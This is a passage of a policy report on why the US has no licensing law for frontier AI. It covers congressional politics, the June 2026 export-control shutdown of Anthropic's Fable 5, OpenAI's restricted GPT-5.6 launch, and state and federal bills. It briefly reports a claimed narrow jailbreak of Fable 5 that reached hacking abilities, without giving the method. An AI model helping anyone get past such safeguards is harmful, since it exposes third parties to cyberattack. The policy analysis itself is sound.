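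None of these figures measures support for a license. Someone who wants "more regulation" might be satisfied with published safety reports, or might want the government to approve every model. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of their effect on electricity bills. Voters approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers that year, so some of the 56 percent may have been worried more about data centers than about what the models can do.

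The figures are still enough to rule out public contentment as the reason Congress did nothing in 2026. They also suggest why a majority was not enough. In the exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats but only 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Republicans controlled what came to a vote, and their own voters were pressing them less. Lawmakers also could not tell from a general wish for regulation whether to choose a license, an audit or a lawsuit. Voters who were unhappy with Congress had to wait until November to elect new members, who would not take office until January.

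### How well the explanations fit

Several explanations are in circulation, and the evidence favors different ones at different times.

Doubts about feasibility explain well why bills stopped including a license. If senators gave up on approval because nobody knew how to test a model, we would expect them to propose tests and studies instead. Hawley and Blumenthal did so in 2025, and the Romney group also replaced its license with something weaker. But these doubts cannot explain why Congress passed no general law on disclosure or incident reporting, since a company can report an accident without a reliable test for dangerous capabilities. Cruz and Altman also objected in 2025 mainly that requiring approval would slow the country down, and did not argue that the tests were too poor.

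Industry opposition does not seem to have been decisive. OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the largest developers, both supported licensing in 2023, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework still never became a licensing bill. When the two companies changed their position in 2025, supporters lost a useful argument, but the proposal was already in trouble.

Campaign money as an explanation has a similar timing problem. Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025), from a progressive news site, cites a New York Times report that major AI and technology companies had set aside more than $200 million to defeat critics of AI in the midterms. It also reports that Microsoft had spent nearly $7.5 million on lobbying in 2025 by early December. Such sums could easily make a member of Congress cautious, but the industry lost the moratorium vote 99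 to 1 and had still not obtained preemption by December 2026. Companies seem to have been better at helping to stop bills than at passing their own, as is common in a legislature where a bill can fail at many points.

If ideology and the argument about China helped block the proposals, senators' attitudes should have changed sharply in January 2025, and the hearings show that they did. Senators asked Altman in 2023 how to control AI and in 2025 how to build it faster. The change directly affected the main surviving proposal, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, because the Senate sent it to the committee led by Cruz, who had attacked prior approval a few months earlier. But party doesn't explain everything. Hawley is a Republican, as is Graham, who was among the first senators to suggest a license, and the cautious roadmap of 2024 came from a Senate under Democratic control. The election probably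 made an already unlikely licensing law very unlikely.

Divided jurisdiction slowed the legislation but does not appear to have been the main obstacle, since even bills that cleared committee did not move quickly. The Great American AI Act covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed it, so Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills. The FRONTIER Act went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. House leaders still had to schedule floor time, and Johnson did not want to hurry. Rivalries between committees may continue under Democrats, since some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

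Preemption took up much of the bargaining from 2025 onward, though it can't explain the failures of 2023 and 2024. It probably both hurt and helped the chances of passing a law. It divided people who agreed about audits and incident reports, as the dispute between Trahan and Obernolte shows, but it also gave companies a reason to accept some federal rules in exchange for relief from state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned that this bargain would get harder as more states passed different laws.

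The last explanation is that Congress acts after a disaster, and AI had not yet caused one that the public could see. Liccardo made this argument in September, comparing AI to social media, where Congress had also waited for documented harm. Drug law followed the same pattern, as Congress gave the FDA new powers after the poisonings of the 1930s. More recently, by May 2025 both chambers had passed the Take It Down Act, a bill against the online distribution of intimate images, including fakes made with AI. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who wrote it with Cruz, linked such images to more than 20 suicides among young people in one year. The victims were identifiable and the remedy was narrow, so senators who disagreed about AI in general could agree on this bill.

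The Hugging Face attack partly tested this explanation. It led to a burst of proposals, as the explanation predicts, but no law by the start of December. Five months is a short time for Congress, and breaking into a company's computers does not frighten people the way a poisonous medicine does, so the attack may have been too small to settle whether a disaster would lead to a licensing requirement. The bills that followed also suggest that lawmakers might respond to a larger attack with shutdown powers or liability, and still not require approval before release.

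### What the two Congresses plan

The AI measure with the best chance of passing in the outgoing Congress's last weeks was a set of tighter limits on chip exports to China, which lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defense bill. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. In September, Obernolte had hoped to combine his package into one bill for a December vote, but he had also called the process "frustratingly slow".

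Democrats have more ambitious plans for 2027. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She wants enforceable standards written by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The audits would be close to a deployment license if failing one kept a model off the market. Otherwise, the developer would still decide whether to release it.

Some of her colleagues want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes an independent agency with enforcement powers like the FDA's. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models capable of designing their own successors until federal safeguards are in place. Other proposals range from NIST standards to a federal charter like a bank's. National Law Review lists licensing among the subjects on which Democrats disagree.

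Any of the stronger versions would struggle to get enough votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if the Democrats were united, they would need four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, and he said he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Supporters could avoid a separate vote by attaching a license to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the defense bill, but Trump could veto that too.

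## Can Washington stop a model without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline for 18 days, on a legal theory that several lawyers doubted. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of another model at the White House's request. Both companies acted within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement.

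### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This was a notification requirement rather than a license, because it gave officials no power to block a model. If a report had alarmed them, they would have needed another law to do so. Compliance depended on whether a company reported its model, regardless of whether the model was dangerous.

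Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. After that, federal officials relied largely on developers' goodwill to learn about unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the government in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

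### From Mythos to the June order

A scare about hacking prompted the administration's interest in reviewing models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave selected partners early access so they could repair their systems before such a model became widely available. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* relays reports that officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

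In May, Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval, but the draft order that reached Trump that month was voluntary (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Under it, developers could give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners.

Trump was due to sign the draft order on May 21, and the White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. It canceled the event after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump said he disliked "certain aspects" of it and did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. The Washington Times (2026) reports worry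 in the industry that a 90-day window could delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that cut the window to 30 days. The May draft had already ruled out mandatory licensing, so the shorter window is the objectors' clearest gain.

### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

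The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

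The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on September 15, the government could start work on August 2 and would have had the model for 44 days by the public launch. Under the May draft, it could have started on June 3.

Section 3(c) bars reading that section of the order as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limits only what officials can do under section 3 and doesn't affect their powers under other laws. Trump also included a standard clause denying companies any right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer could not have sued to enforce 3(c).

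The order is also narrow because its test concerns only cyber capabilities, whereas the 2023 case for licensing rested heavily on biological weapons. The order would not cover a model that had weak cyber capabilities but could give good guidance on making a pathogen.

Critics disagreed about how voluntary the arrangement was. Lennett quotes Senator Sanders, who thought the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer, who wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". The law firm Ropes & Gray expected that companies that stayed out might face informal pressure, and noted that developers may not know in advance whether a classified threshold covers their model. The framework did not exist yet, so these were predictions. The government's next move, ten days later, did not depend on the framework.

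### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5, a new model on sale to the public, and Claude Mythos 5. "Until further notice", the company would need a license to export either model to any country or give any "foreign person" access anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, quotes the letter. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

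Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick cited legal powers in his letter but did not explain the danger. Public reporting partly explained it. Another American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, a method known as a jailbreak, and reach their full hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the warning had been right, foreign intelligence services could have used the same method over the weekend, which is an argument for acting before explaining.

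Anthropic disputed nearly all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Its staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, but argued that no developer could release any model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one used by hundreds of millions of people.

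Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the jailbreak was. Either way, if every model on the market has some narrow weakness, having one cannot explain why officials stopped these two.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 he exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that his letter cited "significant progress" in negotiations. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

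According to DW, a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen tied the withdrawal to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them. GovCon Wire lists four commitments Anthropic made to the government, including pre-release access and evaluation. Under the June order, such access was supposed to be voluntary for developers.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, through which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a license to export a particular item. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a separate regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

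Both powers apply to exports, and it is doubtful that using a chatbot counts as receiving one. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights stay in the data center. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that the bureau still had them on its website. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which the firm takes as a sign that the bureau did not already have it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

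The government's best answer is probably that access would leak the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often warned of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Engineers can similarly work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export under the same rules.

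The letter was also far broader than the regulation behind it. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the license requirement applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls that unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. An order limited to users in China and Russia would have been easier to defend on this point.

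Congress also asked questions. A June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, described the action as a significant new use of export powers. According to S&P Global (2026), the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, including the restriction Legion wanted a court to strike down. The department was therefore able to keep two models offline for 18 days on doubtful authority, because Anthropic obeyed at once and a lawsuit takes longer than that to resolve.

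The same method would work less well against other models. A company that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export rules also exempt software that is already in wide circulation. According to Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exemption, and the developer of a published open-weight model would have a stronger one. And a Chinese company that runs its model on servers in China isn't exporting anything from the United States.

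### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 26, the day of the first exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to an initial group of about 20 partners. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked it to limit the launch, according to Quartz (2026). Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before the launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In public, OpenAI described the limits as a short-term step at the government's request and said it expected a general release within weeks. It also said such a process should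 not become "the long-term default".

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. That was legally correct, because no one had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But Anthropic's two best models had been restricted for two weeks, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. This threat can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, since its talks with the administration had begun before Anthropic's shutdown.

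OpenAI supported government testing. On the day Trump signed the June order, it published a paper calling for a law that would require CAISI to test the most powerful models before release. But it objected in June to officials choosing its customers for an unspecified period without a law authorizing it.

### Was this licensing in practice?

The Fable 5 directive was a licensing requirement in one literal sense, because Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an export license. But an export license determines who may receive a product, while the proposals of 2023 and 2024 were about whether a model was safe enough to release at all. For customers, the directive worked more like a stop order, because the government acted first and the model was already on sale. The handling of GPT-5.6 came closer to a deployment license, because officials had to approve customers before they could use the model,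 even though OpenAI would not have broken any licensing law by releasing it to them without that approval.

The table sets both cases beside a deployment license as Congress might reasonably have written one.

| | Well-drafted deployment license | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials act | Before release | After release | Before general release |
| Who is covered | Every developer above a threshold | One company | One company |
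| Criteria | Published in advance | None given in the letter | None published |
| Time limit | Set by law | "Until further notice" | None published; OpenAI hoped for weeks |
| How to contest a decision | Appeal within the agency, then a court | Private negotiation; a customer's lawsuit | Private negotiation |
| How it ends | A written decision on the evidence | A letter, after the company made commitments | A broader launch, once officials have no more concerns |

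Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". That seems a better description than licensing, because the government had some of a licensing agency's power over these two companies but almost none of the obligations such an agency has.

Equal treatment is the most important of these obligations. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that a government role in early access could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. His warning was about the June order, but it applies at least as well to a secret letter addressed to one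 company.

The difference may also have an innocent explanation. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials heard about a jailbreak, whereas they could still ask OpenAI to wait. Published criteria would have let outsiders check which explanation was right.

Unlike this approach, a statute would have required a review of every covered model, including the many that never worried anyone, and developers would have paid for all the reviews. But companies could have planned around a review of known length, which they cannot do with 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under its own draft bill, a judge would have decided whether to block a release.

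The administration could make its approach more regular without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department use a temporary category of the export control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer could see them. The department would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

### The unpublished testing framework

By August 3 the administration had finished the voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June, almost exactly on schedule. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this but would not describe the contents. Company representatives reviewed the document at the White House the next day. The administration had not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and no public version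 seems to have appeared by early December.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three anonymous people familiar with it. Nobody outside the process can check their account against the policy's text.

If they are right, the exemption makes little difference for now. Open models were less capable than the best American ones, so most would presumably have fallen below the NSA's threshold. The exemption would matter once an open model was good enough at hacking to cross that threshold. The government would then get an early look at models that a company can switch off, but not at the open model, which nobody can recall after release. The exemption also spares open developers the delay and expense that Ng and LeCun had feared from licensing in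 2023, which may be why officials wanted it.

Keeping the framework secret raises the problem of entrenchment again. A large company that has read the rules can prepare its next model for them, while a newcomer whose model turns out to be covered would have to learn them during its own review, much like the first maker of a new medical device. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. The White House could publish how long a review takes and who gets early access while still keeping the test questions secret.

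### The September accord

On September 29, the heads or senior executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* describes the accord as covering outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on how models behave, with cyberattacks among the main risks. Signing was voluntary, and the accord appears to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

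Five days later he set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to make recommendations. If the 120 days began on October 4, the recommendations are due around February 1, 2027. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* reports that the group will review how companies report hacks and other incidents and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". That wording would allow more letters like Lutnick's and does not suggest a new approval system.

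Clayton has gone somewhat further in public, saying in October that Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", and that developers were responsible if their products broke into other people's systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Such a rule would restore part of what Trump gave up when he revoked Biden's order, though officials would learn about accidents and not about training runs.

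The accord gained some deadlines on December 3, when members of the task force met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company promised to have an in-house team and an outside auditor monitoring its models' safety by the end of 2026. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. None of the steps announced that day would require a company to withhold a model if its auditor objected.

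## What did American lawmakers require instead of approval?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier models, but none requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. Legislators in California and New York first passed stronger bills that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed hers on the understanding that lawmakers would remove the prohibition.

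### SB 1047: a safety decision the developer made itself

California state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The April 8 version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024, so a developer could not have escaped the law just by finding a more efficient algorithm.

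Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to having one. The bill defined hazardous capabilities by the harm they would make significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
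- at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts by itself in ways that would be crimes if a person did them
- other threats of comparable severity

A developer that could rule all this out would have certified that to the Division under penalty of perjury and started training. Any other developer would have had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and send the Division a safety protocol naming the tests and results that would count as proof of safety. It could not have begun training while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After training, it would have had to test the model, and it could not have released the model to the public while there was still an unreasonable risk of someone misusing it.

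The developer itself answered much the same questions that a licensing agency would have asked. The Division could review certifications, write guidance, accredit outside auditors and charge fees. It could not refuse a release, and it might not have known about one beforehand, because a developer that cleared its model after training could file the certification up to 30 days after the public launch. Only a court could stop a model, at the Attorney General's request and in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The court could even order the developer to delete the weights.

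Because testing standards were lacking, the bill treated a developer's safety determination as unreasonable if it ignored a risk, or a weakness in its tests, that a recognized testing body or another developer of a comparable model had already identified. The standard would have risen as the industry learned more, without officials having to set a pass mark. But the first company to meet a new danger would have had no one else's findings to go by.

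Fines could reach 10 percent of the model's cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million, not counting labor, would have risked a fine of $20 million and then $60 million. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the Division within 72 hours, and the operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computation to train a covered model.

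### The amendments and the veto

A later version of the California Legislature's bill replaced the compulsory safety determination with an optional "limited duty exemption" for developers that could show their models were safe enough. The next changes removed the exemption, put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and required third-party audits from 2028, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Before the summer ended, lawmakers dropped the Division and kept only the board, whose nine members the governor and the legislature would have appointed, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

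The bill that reached the governor gave the state body less power than the April version did, but it still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was its most important remaining duty, because a developer whose paperwork was in order could still have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that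 California could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

Newsom's first objection is an argument for covering more models, which is hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for the largest companies, so it also misses small, dangerous models. The two bills differ mainly in what they require for the models they cover. Newsom's position is easier to defend in terms of the burden on companies, since a crude threshold does less harm when a company it wrongly covers only has to publish a report.

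### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also announced that leading experts would help the state develop AI safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). This led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Soon after the final report came out, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include its findings, MultiState adds. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin describes SB 1047 as "a stricter version of the new law" in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

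Every developer above the compute threshold must issue a transparency report for each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These larger developers must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

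Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

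Wiener had to give up the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the requirement that models can be shut down, and the identity checks by computing operators. The remaining provisions cover documents and promises, and releasing a dangerous model does not in itself violate them.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York followed a similar path in a single bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing. It barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

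This bill would not have required an official's permission either. A developer would have judged the risk itself, and the Attorney General could have sued if she disagreed. The court would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable" meant, but American courts apply a standard of reasonableness in every negligence case. A developer that had ignored its own alarming test results would have struggled to defend the release.

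Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments, which New York enacted in 2026. The amendments replaced most of the text with duties modeled on SB 53 and removed the ban. The final law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is stricter than California's because it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts them under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, though that office cannot block a model's release.

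| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as finally agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Those training models above 10^26 operations, or of similar ability | Those above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Those with a frontier model and $100 million in computing costs | Similar to SB 53 |
| Main documents | Safety protocol and certifications, sent to the state | Published framework and transparency reports | Published safety protocol, with redactions | Published framework and transparency reports |
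| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official who can delay a release | None, though a court could stop a model that posed an imminent threat | None | None, though the Attorney General could sue | None |

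In one case, the White House opposed even a disclosure requirement. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill in 2026 that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The administration told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

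### Who checks the plan?

Illinois's law, SB 315, applies to large developers and is the only one of the three state laws to require third-party audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. The audits are annual and begin in 2028, so a model could be on sale for most of a year before an auditor examined how its developer had handled it. Because the audits concern compliance, an auditor can catch a company that promised to test whether its model could help with biological weapons and did not, but a company that promised very little may pass.

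Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, focused on auditors. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would originally have had the state designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers some protection against lawsuits. Neither bill, in these versions, would have required developers to pass an audit before releasing a model.

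Rules on auditors matter because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia raised this conflict of interest at a Washington event in December, and that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said there that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. Schruers represents companies that would have to undergo the audits, but his point is valid, because an auditor without a standard can check only whether a company does what it said it would do.

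### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is meant to supply that standard. It began as part of Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, and they introduced it as a separate bill on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of those sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, as saying it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

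The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duty, each of which includes the duties of the level before.

| Developer | How it qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit |
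| Very large frontier | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier to assess how well it controls catastrophic risk |

The revenue tests leave a gap. A laboratory that had not yet sold anything would have only the duties in the first row, even if it were spending $20 billion of investors' money on one enormous model. The new Commerce Department official who would run the system could not close the gap, because the bill allows that official to raise the thresholds but has no provision for lowering them.

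In the most ambitious part of the bill, verifiers would decide whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test close to the one Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the timetable: an assessment at least every six months, 14 days for the developer to respond, 7 more for the verifier to give its opinion, and a report to the government within 30 days. A developer could release a model despite a bad opinion. The verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce only if it thought the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would then have 72 hours to do so.

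The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. If a final order directly followed a provisional one, the government could stop a model for about four and a half months before it had to renew the order. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and then go to court. Courts have demanded much the same safeguards of permit systems.

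This power could delay a release, which nothing in the state laws could do, and a company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day. But the Secretary would have to show that catastrophe was present or impending, so a model that had only scored worryingly well on a test of biological knowledge would probably still go on sale.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department had to use this procedure, rather than an export letter, to take Fable 5 offline. The department might have replied that it was acting against foreign intelligence services, not a catastrophe, so the clause might not have prevented the shutdown.

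Besides letting stricter state laws survive, Trahan's November rewrite would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Trahan had not released the rewrite's full text by the end of November. The original bill was still in committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows.

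### A kill switch, or a judge

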